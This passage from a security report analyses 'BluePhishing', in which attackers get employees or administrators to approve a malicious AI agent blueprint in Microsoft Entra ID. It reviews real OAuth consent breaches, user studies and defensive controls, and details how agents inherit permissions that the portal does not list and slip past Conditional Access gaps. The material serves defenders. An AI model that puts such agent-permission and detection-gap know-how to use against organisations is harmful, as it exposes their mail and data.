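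It is less clear whether criminals would use BluePhishing. Device code phishing already works through cheap kits, gives the attacker a token at once and is unlikely to be affected by the consent policies that Microsoft has been tightening. For an attacker who wants one employee's mailbox, BluePhishing is more work for a less certain result. It is more useful to an attacker who can deceive an administrator, whose approval applies much more widely. It could also become more attractive if many companies block device codes, as Microsoft advises most of them to do.

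### What security companies can count

Figures like Huntress's show that a method is in use and roughly where, but they don't show the approval rate, which Proofpoint's experiment also left open. Huntress knows of 326 victims. If the attackers sent codes to 32,600 people, they deceived one in a hundred, but if they sent them to 3.26 million, they deceived only one in ten thousand. Those two rates would mean very different risks for a company like Halden.

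A precise rate for device codes would still be a poor guide to BluePhishing, because the victim sees a different request. The sign-in page for a device code doesn't list requested permissions, whereas approving a blueprint means agreeing to add an agent to the company. People might be more careful with a blueprint request, or they might find it more familiar.

The sources also count different things. Barracuda counts attacks, Group-IB counts domains, Microsoft counts emails and organisations, and Island counts "hundreds of victim submissions". Origo's *ChatGPT-t vagy Geminit használsz?* (2026) points out that the submissions do not show how many accounts the attackers got into. The submissions may also come from fewer than hundreds of people, because the attackers could deliberately reject a correct password or code so that the victim enters another.

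Investigators also cannot always tell from a break-in what the attacker did next. IT Brew's *What is device token phishing?* notes that three companies, including Huntress, did not say in their reports on device code phishing from early 2026 whether data theft or fraud had followed.

A security company also sees only the organisations that send it data. The 305 victims Huntress identified could be nearly all of the campaign's victims or a small fraction. Its customers may be smaller than average or better protected, and attackers may treat them differently. Microsoft sees much more because it runs the service, but its report describes campaigns it chose to write about, which may not be typical.

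Huntress and Proofpoint could count only the attacks they recognised in their own data. Huntress grouped the rogue devices by their names, which the attackers had written in one format, and by the outdated version of Windows that every device reported, a default setting in a public toolkit. Proofpoint grouped the fake apps by similarities in the addresses they sent people to. More careful attackers would have left fewer such traces and might be missing from both counts.

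Nearly all of these companies, including Microsoft, sell protection against the attacks they describe. Microsoft also owns the pages that the attackers misuse, so it has a reason to stress that it found no flaw in its own code, as it did when it wrote about Storm-2372. These interests are more likely to affect which numbers a company emphasises than whether the numbers are true. Help Net Security's article on Huntress's findings opens with a figure of 468 devices, though fewer people were deceived. Proofpoint's report on fake apps cites nearly 3,000 accounts, though the company could connect the apps to only five takeovers.

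Microsoft is best placed to look for BluePhishing itself, because Entra ID handles every approval of an outside blueprint, including those in tenants that no security company watches. Microsoft could count the approvals of blueprints that it later judged malicious, and the people who opened the same consent pages but refused.

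## Investigations of break-ins through approved apps

Investigations of single incidents can show what an intruder did between the first message and the theft of data, which victim counts rarely show. The four incidents in this section all involved ordinary apps, and the last turned out not to be an attack.

### One approval at Cyberhaven

Cyberhaven sells tools that protect companies' data, including a Chrome extension distributed through Google's Chrome Web Store. In December 2024, someone emailed Cyberhaven's publicly listed support address. According to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025), the email claimed that the extension had broken the store's policies and was at risk of removal, and it included a link for accepting the policies.

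The link led to Google's real approval page, where an employee approved an app called "Privacy Policy Extension" on 24 December. Cyberhaven (2024) reports that the employee had multifactor authentication and was enrolled in Google's Advanced Protection, but received no multifactor prompt. The attacker did not obtain the employee's password. Cyberhaven's chief executive, Ting (2024), wrote in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* that the attack had compromised the employee's "credentials", but the technical account in Cyberhaven (2024) is more precise and fits how OAuth consent works.

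The app asked for permission to "see, edit, update, or publish" extensions, according to heise online's *Login data and chatGPT keys targeted*, which draws on research by the security company Sekoia. That permission doesn't mention mail or files, so an employee who had learned to watch for requests to read email might have thought it harmless. The permission let the attacker replace Cyberhaven's extension. The attacker copied a clean version, added code and uploaded the result, which passed Google's security review. Browsers then began to install it as an automatic update.

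The malicious code was active for about 25 hours, from 1:32 am UTC on 25 December to 2:50 am on 26 December. Ting writes that the security team detected the compromise at 11:54 pm on 25 December and removed the malicious version within an hour. The code therefore stayed active for about two hours after the removal, probably in browsers that had not yet received the clean version.

When a logged-in user visited Facebook, the code sent the attacker the user's access token, cookies, and details of any business and advertising accounts. It also looked for QR codes on Facebook pages, which Cyberhaven believes was an attempt to get past further sign-in checks. Some machines had downloaded different instructions that mentioned ChatGPT. Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) concludes that the code could not send anything under those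 instructions, so the loss still appeared limited to Facebook account data.

None of the people who lost data had approved the app. At Halden, Marta's approval would expose what she can read. But if her job let her publish software that customers install, an app acting for her could reach all those customers. The reach of a delegated permission depends on everything the approver can do, so a list of the files and messages they can open may leave out the most dangerous part. Cyberhaven responded by stopping employees from approving apps themselves and removing several senior developers' permanent access to the store.

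### How many extensions the attackers hijacked

Cyberhaven was one of many targets. Its *Final analysis* (2025) cites an investigation by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which identified more than 30 other potentially compromised extensions with over 2.6 million users in total. DomainTools judges the attackers more likely to be criminals than a state.

That figure is too high for this attack. Carnegie Mellon University's *Google Chrome Extensions Vulnerabilities* (2025) separates 20 extensions hijacked by phishing developers for control of their store accounts from others that tracked users with a third-party library. SecurityWeek's *Cyberhaven Chrome Extension Hack Linked to Widening Supply Chain Campaign* reports that developers had added such code themselves to earn money. The 20 hijacked extensions had about 1.46 million users, including about 400,000 for Cyberhaven's, according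 to researchers' counts at the time.

Even the 1.46 million figure counts people who used the extensions, not people who lost data. To lose data in the Cyberhaven case, a user had to be logged in to Facebook on a browser that installed the update during those 25 hours. If each hijacking took one approval, as at Cyberhaven, approvals by about 20 people exposed more than a million browsers.

### Midnight Blizzard's route between two tenants

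Microsoft (2024) announced on 19 January 2024 that intruders had stolen email from its senior leaders and employees in its cybersecurity, legal and other departments. It blamed Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how intruders got in without deceiving anyone. They used a password spray, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts, but limited it to a small number of accounts and attempts and sent their traffic through home internet connections to avoid notice. One password worked on an old account in a test tenant, where Microsoft had not turned on multifactor authentication.

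The test tenant gave the group access to an old test app that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The group took over the app and created more apps of its own. It created a new user account in the corporate environment, which it used to consent to the new apps. It then used the old test app to give the new ones the full_access_as_app permission, which allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

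As with Adatum's app at Contoso, whoever controlled the app in one tenant could act in the other. Datadog later reproduced this pattern with an agent blueprint in its cross-tenant test. Midnight Blizzard used it successfully against Microsoft, a large and well-defended company, though Microsoft owned both tenants.

Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* points out that Microsoft's account of the attack does not specify in which tenant the group created its new apps. Wiz also infers that the test app held two very powerful Graph permissions, one for managing every app and one for granting permissions to apps. The inference about granting permissions is stronger, because Microsoft states that the group used the test app to grant the mailbox permission. The inference about managing apps depends on Wiz's assumption that the group avoided creating apps in the closely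 watched corporate tenant.

The intrusion began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024. Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024) quotes the company's filing to US regulators, which dates the end of the mailbox access to about 13 January, roughly seven weeks after the intrusion began. Microsoft's investigators traced the attack using records of Exchange activity and what they already knew about the group. Microsoft had extended the same audit logging to more customers only in 2023, so many companies would have struggled to find such an attack a year earlier.

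In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached source code or customer environments, and believed the group had at first been looking for information about itself. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen email to get into internal systems and some source code repositories. Some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft.

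Those customers included the US government. The cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 24-02*, which calls the theft a "grave and unacceptable risk" to federal agencies. It told them to find out what the stolen correspondence contained and to replace any exposed credentials. Permission to read mail can therefore expose more than the mail itself, because people put passwords and keys in messages. An attacker whom Jonas had allowed to read all 500 mailboxes at Halden could search them for those credentials.

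### An app that outlasted a password change

In October 2025, Proofpoint described a much smaller case than that of Midnight Blizzard, which had a state's resources. It began with an ordinary account takeover. The attacker had probably captured the victim's sign-in with Tycoon, the kit that relays sign-ins from a fake page to the real one. With the stolen session, the attacker registered an app in the victim's tenant, named it "test", and gave it permission to read the victim's mail and to keep its access.

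After about four days, the victim's password changed. Proofpoint then saw failed sign-in attempts, so the change had blocked the attacker's original way in. But the app was still there and still had its permissions. Someone who checked only the sign-in records would have seen the attacker locked out and might have closed the case.

The incident confirms that changing a password does not revoke an app's access, as Microsoft's table of refresh tokens implies. It is weaker evidence about the loss, because an app's permission to read a mailbox does not show how much mail the attacker read, either during the four days or afterwards.

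In this case, the attacker had already broken into the victim's account and used it to approve the attacker's own app, so no employee had to be persuaded at that point. In BluePhishing, the attacker gets in through the approval itself. An investigator could also find the registration of "test" because it took place in the victim's tenant, unlike the registration of an outside blueprint.

The closest parallel with agents is the theft of Piotr's account, which under the new default would let an intruder create a blueprint inside Halden's tenant. Proofpoint's case makes that scenario more credible, because a real attacker left an app behind for the sake of a single mailbox. A name like "test" also suggests that the disguise took little effort. Many tenants contain forgotten apps with similar names, and administrators may hesitate to delete one that a colleague could be using.

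### The approval that proved honest

In December 2025, an employee gave ChatGPT access to a work mailbox. Red Canary investigated the approval and found that the app was OpenAI's own. No one had deceived the employee, and there was no break-in.

If the same inquiry concerned a criminal's app named "ChatGPT", the tenant's log would contain the same kinds of entry, a new service principal and a consent, with the same employee's name beside them. The sign-in would also look normal, because the real employee would have made it from their usual computer and passed the company's checks. SC Media notes that attackers who abuse OAuth tokens can keep their access for months while appearing in audit logs as authorised applications.

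An app's permissions aren't enough to establish whether it is malicious either. An attacker wants permission to read correspondence and lasting access to it, but a legitimate assistant that summarises correspondence needs both too, since it may have to work while the employee is away.

An investigator can check the app's identifier and the tenant that owns it, which are harder for an attacker to copy than a name. This works well for a famous product whose identifier is known, but less well for a small supplier that nobody at the company has heard of, because an honest new firm has no more of a record than an attacker's new tenant. The investigator may then have to ask the employee why they approved the app and where the link came from.

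Such checks take time, and most will involve legitimate apps. As a hypothetical example, if one in 1,000 approvals of mail access were malicious and each took 15 minutes to check, a company that reviewed every approval would need 250 hours of work for each attack it found. Analysts who have cleared several hundred legitimate apps in a row may also start to rush their checks.

If the employee was not an administrator, the company had probably not adopted Microsoft's default consent policy, which was scheduled to restrict access to mail by then.

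The same inquiry would be harder with an agent, because the investigator might have to trace the agent back to its blueprint principal to find permissions that aren't listed in the agent's own entry.

### Which steps of BluePhishing have happened with ordinary apps

Attackers have carried out most steps of the BluePhishing chain with ordinary apps, though no single attack included all of those steps. The table gives the best example of each step and how it differs from BluePhishing.

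| Step in BluePhishing | Case with ordinary apps | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A deceived person approves an outsider's request on a genuine page | Cyberhaven | Google's page, and a permission to publish software |
| Control of a template in one tenant gives access in another | Midnight Blizzard | The attackers took over an app that the target already trusted |
| The attacker creates more accounts after getting in | Midnight Blizzard | The attackers needed an app with unusual powers |
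| The new accounts read company data | Midnight Blizzard | Mailboxes, where Proofpoint's experiment read users and groups |
| Access survives a password change | Proofpoint's incident | The attacker already controlled the victim's account |

No known case involves an agent at any of these steps. The first row matters most because laboratory tests could not supply that evidence. An employee of Cyberhaven, a security company, approved a stranger's app despite having a well-protected account. However, the email gave the employee a reason to hurry, and the permission the app requested fit the email's story about the extension. An invitation to add an AI agent might be less urgent.

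Creating more accounts is easier in BluePhishing than it was for Midnight Blizzard, because the permission to do so comes automatically. If Wiz is right, Midnight Blizzard depended on a test app that happened to hold some of the most powerful permissions in the system. But the group could then grant its new apps access to mail, whereas a malicious blueprint's agents get only the access someone has approved for them.

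None of the four cases shows an account inheriting permissions that an administrator cannot see on the account's entry, or an attacker naming an innocent employee as sponsor. The only evidence for these parts of BluePhishing is still Microsoft's documentation and the laboratory tests.

### Which cases become public

The investigations of real attacks describe attacks that succeeded and that someone noticed. If a developer deleted the false policy email, researchers had no hijacked extension to find. Case reports seldom include approvals that did not lead to a successful attack, but Proofpoint's figures for the fake apps do.

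Companies also have different reasons to publish. Cyberhaven had to warn the customers whose browsers ran the malicious code. Microsoft reported its break-in to regulators, and the stolen email concerned governments. If an attacker read one mailbox at Halden, the company might tell only its insurer and a few suppliers. While investigating Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft found that the group had also targeted other organisations. It notified them but did not name them in its report, so readers cannot learn from those cases.

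The published cases probably also understate the average length of access. The malicious extension ran for about 25 hours and Midnight Blizzard read mail for several weeks, and both periods are known because a security team found the intruder. An app that has gone unnoticed for three years is not among the published cases. The bias could be worse for agents if their missing permissions lead an administrator to close an inquiry early.

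Most of these accounts also come from the company that suffered the attack or from one that sells protection against it. Cyberhaven hired Booz Allen Hamilton to examine the malicious code, which makes its description of that code more reliable. Microsoft investigated itself, and its first announcement stressed that no vulnerability in its products had caused the attack. Its later admission that it had lost source code makes its account more credible, since an outsider would have had difficulty discovering that loss.

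## Studies of consent screens and phishing training

Proofpoint recommends raising users' awareness as one defense against BluePhishing, on the assumption that better-informed people would refuse the request. Incident reports rarely mention the people who refused, but researchers can count them in surveys and experiments.

### Apps that people forget they approved

People often lose track of the apps they have given access to their accounts. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 Google users, then asked 214 of them to install a browser extension that read the actual list of apps connected to their accounts.

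Of the 214 participants, 143 had at least one outside app with access to Google data. The researchers showed each person up to three of their apps: the oldest, the newest and one picked at random. A third had forgotten approving at least one of these apps, and 49% had not known that at least one could access data in their account. People remembered their newest app no better than their oldest. About four in five said they rarely or never reviewed the list of apps with access.

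If Halden's security team asked Marta months later whether she had approved an agent, she might misremember, so the tenant's records would be more reliable than her answer.

A few participants also said they trusted an app because it worked with Google. One wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google." These were answers to an open question, so they don't show how common the belief is. A similar belief about Microsoft would help an attacker whose request appears on a genuine Microsoft page.

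### Understanding a request and refusing it

People can forget an approval that they understood at the time. *OAuthHub* (2026) includes a survey of about 100 people in the United States, who saw permission requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability. Between 91% and 97% understood that each app would get full access to the data in question, and over 40% said they would probably refuse. One participant objected that Uber did not need to see all their emails. When the researchers offered narrower access through their own system, the share likely to refuse Zoom fell from 42.5% to 12%.

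Survey participants answered questions about what the permissions meant before making a decision, so they had to think about the permissions. They also had no work that depended on their answer. The result shows that people can understand such requests when they pay attention, but not how often they do so in a normal working day.

Comparing options can also change people's choices. In *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions* (2023), 200 people chose how to sign in to one of four websites. They then saw what data each option would share and chose again. Of the 56 who changed their minds, 48 moved to a more private option. On the shopping site Rakuten, signing in with Google would have given the site access to the user's email messages. Of 50 people, 25 chose Google before the comparison and 10 chose it afterwards. Microsoft's consent page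 shows a single request, so Marta would have no safer alternative to compare it with.

An eye-tracking experiment gives a less hopeful result. Javed and Shehab (2017), in *Look Before You Authorize*, had 60 people install three Facebook apps, the last of which asked for their Social Security number. One group saw the normal page, and a second had to wait three seconds before deciding. The third could not click the buttons until the eye tracker had recorded about three seconds of looking at the permissions. That group later identified 67% of the permissions on average, compared with 30% in the first group and 27% in the second, so the delay alone did not help.

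But only three of the 20 people who had to look at the permissions refused the request for their Social Security number, and nobody in the other two groups did. The difference was not statistically significant. Most participants later said they had noticed the request and found it strange, but approved it because they were in a laboratory.

People probably trust a university researcher more than a stranger's email, so the experiment may overstate how often they would approve. It still shows that someone can read a permission, recognise it as odd and accept it anyway because they trust whoever seems to be asking. Jonas could do the same if the request seemed to come from a colleague.

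### Permission requests from AI agents

No published study appears to have tested whether people would approve a malicious AI agent on a page like Microsoft's. The closest research is about agents that people already use, which ask for permission while they work.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

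*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment that recorded people's actual decisions as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, such as sorting email and planning a trip. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 113 participants explicitly approved most of the actions in which the assistant went too far.

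Software developers may see these prompts many times a day and grow tired of them. Marta would rarely see a page asking her to admit a new agent, so fatigue should matter less for her, but she would also have little experience of what a normal request looks like. An administrator who handles requests all week is more like the developers, though none of these studies tested administrators.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

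The strongest evidence on phishing training comes from a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023.

The organisation randomly divided employees into five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in a simulated phishing email saw a training page. The pages were either static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about the email the person had just received. In the fifth group, the control, people who clicked saw only an error message.

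On average, the failure rate in the trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. After adjusting for differences such as which emails people received, the researchers estimated that the odds of a click were 9.5% lower with training. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

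At Halden, a drop of 1.7 percentage points would mean eight or nine fewer clicks on a message sent to all 500 employees. A message as persuasive as the one about vacation policy would still get about 150 clicks.

The effect was small partly because few people used the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The organisation also required a separate annual security course, but employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long ago.

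The training pages came from Proofpoint's platform, although the organisation adapted some of them. Proofpoint, which recommends awareness as a defence against BluePhishing, sells a form of training that had little effect in this trial. The trial tested particular pages that most people closed almost at once, so it does not show that all awareness advice fails.

### Why other studies report larger benefits

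*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger improvement among more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group. The share who fell for a simulated email dropped from 8.5% in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before returning to normal work, whereas the employees in San Diego could close the page.

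Compulsory training may well work better, but this study cannot establish that because it had no untrained comparison group. The emails also changed during the year, and their success rates ranged from zero to 36%. If the later emails were less convincing, the failure rate would have fallen even if nobody had learned anything.

The study also reports that employees who failed once and took the course were 70% less likely to fail again. The underlying figure is that about 70% of those who failed once did not fail again, which is not the same thing. The overall failure rate was about 5% per email. If everyone had that chance of failing each time, about 74% would get through six more emails without failing, even if the course did nothing.

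One of the emails invited people to register for "CorporateGPT", and 0.5% of recipients fell for it, which, given the group sizes, was probably one person out of about 220. The most successful email looked like a notification from Jira, a tool for tracking work. This is slight evidence that an ordinary work message can fool more people than an invitation to a new AI product, though the emails differed in other ways.

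Training companies dispute the negative findings. In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value*, Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, which sells such training, calls the underlying studies limited and says they did not run campaigns the way his company recommends. He cites ten years of data from 70,000 customers. He has a point about how the training was run, since a trial in which most people skip the training is weak evidence of what full participation could achieve. But even this much customer data does not replace a control group, and customers' click rates could also fall because employees learn to recognise the simulations.

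Records of simulated phishing are also hard to interpret because some employees are consistently more likely to click than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. Someone who clicked in one campaign had a 20% chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9% for someone who had not. The study attributes most of this gap to lasting differences between employees rather than to the effect of clicking and seeing the training page that followed. It estimates that the click and the training page together raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Training pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect.

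Other large studies had results closer to those of the San Diego trial. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months. They found no benefit from voluntary training offered after a click, and some signs that it did harm. Rozema and Davis (2025) also found training ineffective, and click rates in their study rose from 7% to 15% as the emails became harder to recognise.

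Phishing training may work better if it is sent to all employees rather than shown only to those who click. In a typical round at San Diego, about 90% of employees did not click and so did not see the training page. Research described by the University of South Florida (2025) found that sending an explanation to all employees after a test helped them recognise scams for months.

### What a user can check on a genuine page

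These trials mostly counted clicks on links, and none tested whether people would approve an app or an agent. Training that stops Marta from opening an attacker's link would protect her from BluePhishing too, because she would never reach the approval page. If she does reach it, checking the address could do harm, because seeing that the page really is Microsoft's might make her feel safer pressing "Accept".

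The publisher's name is a more useful sign. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2021), Microsoft's consent page warns users when an app published after 8 November 2020 has an unverified publisher. It is unclear whether the page for agent blueprints shows the same warning. If Marta sees the warning, she should ask someone before continuing. If she doesn't, she still needs to be careful, because verification confirms the publisher's identity but not its honesty, and an intruder could have taken over a verified company's blueprint.

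The other sign is the list of permissions. The person who did not want Uber to see all their emails compared the request with what the app was for, and Marta could do the same. A tool for booking meeting rooms has no reason to read her mail, so a request to do so would be a good reason to refuse. But an attacker can choose a story to fit the permissions, as one did at Cyberhaven, so a plausible request is not a good enough reason to accept. Jonas also has to check whether a permission covers one person's data or the whole company's.

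How the user reached the page may be more revealing than anything on it. If Marta chose an agent that Halden had recommended, she has some reason to expect the request. If she followed a link in an unexpected message, she can close the page and ask the IT department, using contact details she already has. She can follow this rule without understanding permissions or telling a genuine page from a fake one. None of these trials tested the rule, and it would not stop every attack, since a message can appear to come from a colleague.

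Reporting the message could also protect other employees. In the campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees reported 5.6% of the simulated emails. At that rate, a message to everyone at Halden would produce about 28 reports, but one sent only to the four administrators would probably produce none.

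## Which controls stop which step of the attack

A BluePhishing attack works only if several steps succeed, so a company can defend itself without relying on every employee to refuse to approve a malicious agent. According to TechRadar, Proofpoint advises companies to warn users about agent consent, restrict who can give it, keep agents' permissions narrow, use Conditional Access and Microsoft's risk detection for agents, and monitor the audit log. The table shows which step of the attack each control affects.

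| Step in the attack | Control | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee approves the blueprint | Limits on user consent | Employees also need help to add ordinary apps | Microsoft and Proofpoint both state that the limits cover blueprints |
| An administrator approves it | A review that refuses broad permissions | Reviewers' time | No known test of how often administrators refuse |
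| Entra ID creates the blueprint principal | An alert on the audit record | Someone must investigate each alert | Microsoft and Proofpoint both describe the records |
| The attacker's program creates agent identities | Disabling or removing the blueprint principal | Honest agents from the same blueprint stop too | Microsoft's documentation |
| An agent identity requests a token | A Conditional Access policy that blocks unapproved agents | Licences, and a list to maintain | Microsoft's documentation, but no known test against BluePhishing |
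| The agent reads data | Narrow permissions and risk detection | Further licences for risk detection | No known detection rates for malicious agents |

### Limits on what employees can approve

Consent settings act earliest in the attack. If Halden turns off user consent, Marta can open the attacker's link but can't approve the blueprint, and nothing enters the tenant. However, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, a company can't block consent to agents without also blocking consent to ordinary apps. A salesperson would then have to ask the IT department before connecting a scheduling tool or granting an existing app another permission.

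SC Media suggests a less strict setting that lets employees approve only apps that have a verified publisher and request only low-impact permissions. An attacker with a newly created tenant would then have to pass Microsoft's identity check or take over a verified company's blueprint. How much this helps depends on which permissions the company classes as low-impact. Techzine's *How attackers use Microsoft agents to steal OAuth tokens* points out that administrators can still approve unverified apps.

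A company can check its own settings by creating a harmless blueprint in a test tenant and asking a colleague with an ordinary account to approve it. The test is worth an afternoon's work because Microsoft's pages on agent consent are sometimes inconsistent and many tenants have old custom policies. Training had only a small effect on clicks in the San Diego trial, so a setting that prevents users from approving agents is more dependable than a warning.

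### What an administrator should refuse

Microsoft's built-in system for requesting approval does not work properly for agents, so Halden needs its own procedure. Jonas could ask what the agent is for, who publishes it and why it needs each permission. He should also contact the supplier using contact details Halden already has, because a link or phone number in the request may lead to the attacker.

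Datadog Security Labs advises administrators to treat a permission for a third-party agent as a permission for the outside tenant that controls it. On that advice, Jonas should refuse to let an assistant read all 500 mailboxes to summarise one person's correspondence. He could offer the supplier a delegated permission instead.

Datadog also suggests asking whether the company can create the blueprint in its own tenant. Halden would then hold the credential, and an attacker who had relied on getting an approval would not have it. But some suppliers run their agents on their own servers and need the credential there. If Halden gave it to them, its only remaining control would be the ability to delete the credential later.

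Several modest approvals can add up to broad access. In an example from The Hacker News' *The New Phishing Click* (2026), one finance employee connects a meeting summariser to a mailbox, a second assistant to the shared drive and a third tool to the customer database, without anyone approving the combination. With blueprints, the permissions can build up in one place because agents can inherit permissions that an administrator adds later. Before approving an addition, Jonas should check which permissions the blueprint principal already holds.

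### Conditional Access for agents

If earlier controls fail to block a malicious blueprint, Conditional Access can still keep its agents from reaching the company's data. Entra ID checks Conditional Access policies each time it issues an access token. Agents cannot supply a second proof of identity, so Microsoft's *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents* lists blocking as the only control available for agent identities. Microsoft describes a policy that blocks every agent identity except those a company has approved, either one by one or by blueprint.

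Under such a policy, Jonas's mistake would still leave the attacker's agents in Halden's directory with permission to read mail, but Entra ID would refuse them tokens until someone added them to the list of exceptions. Microsoft recommends this approach to companies that find a ban on user consent too disruptive. It works best if the person who maintains the list doesn't also approve blueprints.

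The policy has gaps, because a rule applies to whichever account the token represents.

| What is happening | Where the policy must apply |
|---|---|
| An agent uses its own permissions, with no user | Agent identities |
| An agent acts for a signed-in employee | The employee |
| An agent acts through its own user account | Agents' user accounts |
| A blueprint gets a token to create agents | No policy applies |

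The second row matters for Marta. If she approved the false assistant and then signed in to it, its token would represent her, so a policy aimed at agent identities would not stop the assistant. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* shows that Microsoft recently added this warning to its documentation. A separate policy can stop employees from signing in to agents, but Microsoft's template covers all agents, including useful ones, so it is better suited to an emergency than to daily use.

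Microsoft warns that neither a policy for all users nor one that targets a blueprint covers agents' user accounts. Conditional Access also doesn't work in tenants that use security defaults, Microsoft's basic package of sign-in protections. The last row of the table means that an attacker could still add up to 250 agents to the directory. Without tokens, the agents could read nothing, but someone would have to remove them.

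A new blocking policy can break agents that employees rely on, so Microsoft advises companies to start in report-only mode. This mode records what the policy would have blocked but provides no protection.

The licence is a further cost. Microsoft announced in June 2026 that companies already using Conditional Access for agents would need a suitable licence to continue. Entra Diff's *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026), which logs edits to the documentation, shows that the wording changed in August from "starting soon" to a plain requirement. According to Entra Diff's *Howto Target Agent Identities* (2026), a company needs either Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 (Microsoft's product for managing agents), together with Entra ID P1 or Microsoft 365 E3. In June, Microsoft said Agent 365 would require one licence per user, which could mean 500 licences at Halden.

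Compass Security left Conditional Access out of its consent phishing test, and the press accounts of Proofpoint's experiment do not mention testing it either. A company that pays for these policies should test them against a harmless outside blueprint before relying on them.

### Risk detection for agents

Microsoft's ID Protection learns an agent's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as access to unfamiliar resources. This is suited to detecting when an intruder takes over an established agent. An agent that is malicious from the start has no history of legitimate activity, so ID Protection may have little to compare its early activity with.

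In May 2026, Microsoft stated that all risk detections for agents were "offline". Microsoft lists "Offline" as a type of detection, and in ID Protection the term normally means that the system calculates the risk after a sign-in. Datadog, however, took the statement to mean that the feature might not be fully running. Either way, an attacker's agent could get its first tokens before anyone flagged it.

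Microsoft warns that Entra ID can flag an agent as high risk and still issue tokens to it unless a policy blocks high-risk agents. Microsoft provides a ready-made policy that does this, and Halden should check that it is switched on. Risk-based policies require Agent 365 plus either Entra ID P2 or Microsoft 365 E5, and in June Microsoft still marked the agent risk condition as a preview. There are no known figures for how many malicious agents the system catches. In the rogue device campaign, a different Microsoft tool raised an incident for only 25 of 47 victims.

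### Audit records and blueprint identifiers

An approval leaves records in the victim's tenant, so a security team can set an alert for every new blueprint principal. Entra ID logs the creation of an agent identity as "Add service principal", the same name it uses for ordinary apps. According to Microsoft's guide to disabling agents, the agentType field in each record distinguishes the two. Any value other than "notAgentic" means an agent was involved.

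If the attacker's program created 250 agents in a few minutes, it would leave 250 such records linked to the same blueprint, which a simple alert could catch. But a careful attacker would create only one agent, so the alert on the blueprint principal is more valuable, because every version of the attack needs that object.

A customer's tenant does not show an outside blueprint's credentials, but Datadog found that the sign-in logs show what kind of credential the blueprint used to sign in. A plain secret is easier to steal than a certificate, so its use is a reason to question the supplier, though many honest developers use secrets too. Investigators have to search both the service principal sign-ins, where agent identities appear, and the user sign-ins, where agents' user accounts appear.

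A blueprint has the same identifier in every tenant that accepts it, so if one company discovered a malicious blueprint and shared its identifier, others could search for it within minutes. Microsoft's *View and manage agent identity blueprints in your tenant* describes the search filter. This search can only find blueprints that someone has already reported, and an attacker could make a new one for each target. Since nobody has reported a real attack, defenders may have nothing to search for yet. Honest suppliers could also publish their blueprints' identifiers, so that Jonas could compare them with the one in a request.

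### When the portal does not list a permission

If an agent's entry looks empty, the defender should open the blueprint principal instead, because the agent can inherit permissions from it. Entra ID gives the agent the permissions *D* ∪ (*B* ∩ *I*), where *D* is the set granted directly to the agent, *B* is the set granted to the blueprint principal and *I* is the set that the developer lets agents inherit.

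Halden can see *D* and *B*, but *I* depends on settings in the attacker's tenant. The safe assumption is that the agent holds everything in *D* ∪ *B*. This overstates the agent's access if the developer has turned inheritance off, but losing some time on the investigation is better than risking leaving the attacker in place.

The identity security company Semperis found that the beta version of Microsoft Graph is another place to check for inherited permissions. Its researchers set up these permissions, queried an agent through both the beta and the standard version, v1.0, and found fields for them only in the beta. This may explain why Proofpoint reportedly found nothing in Graph, if its researchers used v1.0 or tested before Microsoft added the fields. Many audit tools could miss inherited permissions for the same reason.

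An agent's user account needs a separate check because it can gain access through groups and roles. Microsoft's rules bar these accounts from privileged administrator roles, but Semperis assigned them three of the 32 roles marked as privileged, including AI Administrator. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes a commercial tool that maps what an attacker could reach by taking over a blueprint and its agents.

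None of these checks shows what an agent has read. For that, Halden needs the activity records of its mail and file services.

### Removing a malicious blueprint

Resetting Marta's password does not help, since the attacker's program never used it. Compass Security's description of the system implies that the clean-up has to include the blueprint, which holds the credential.

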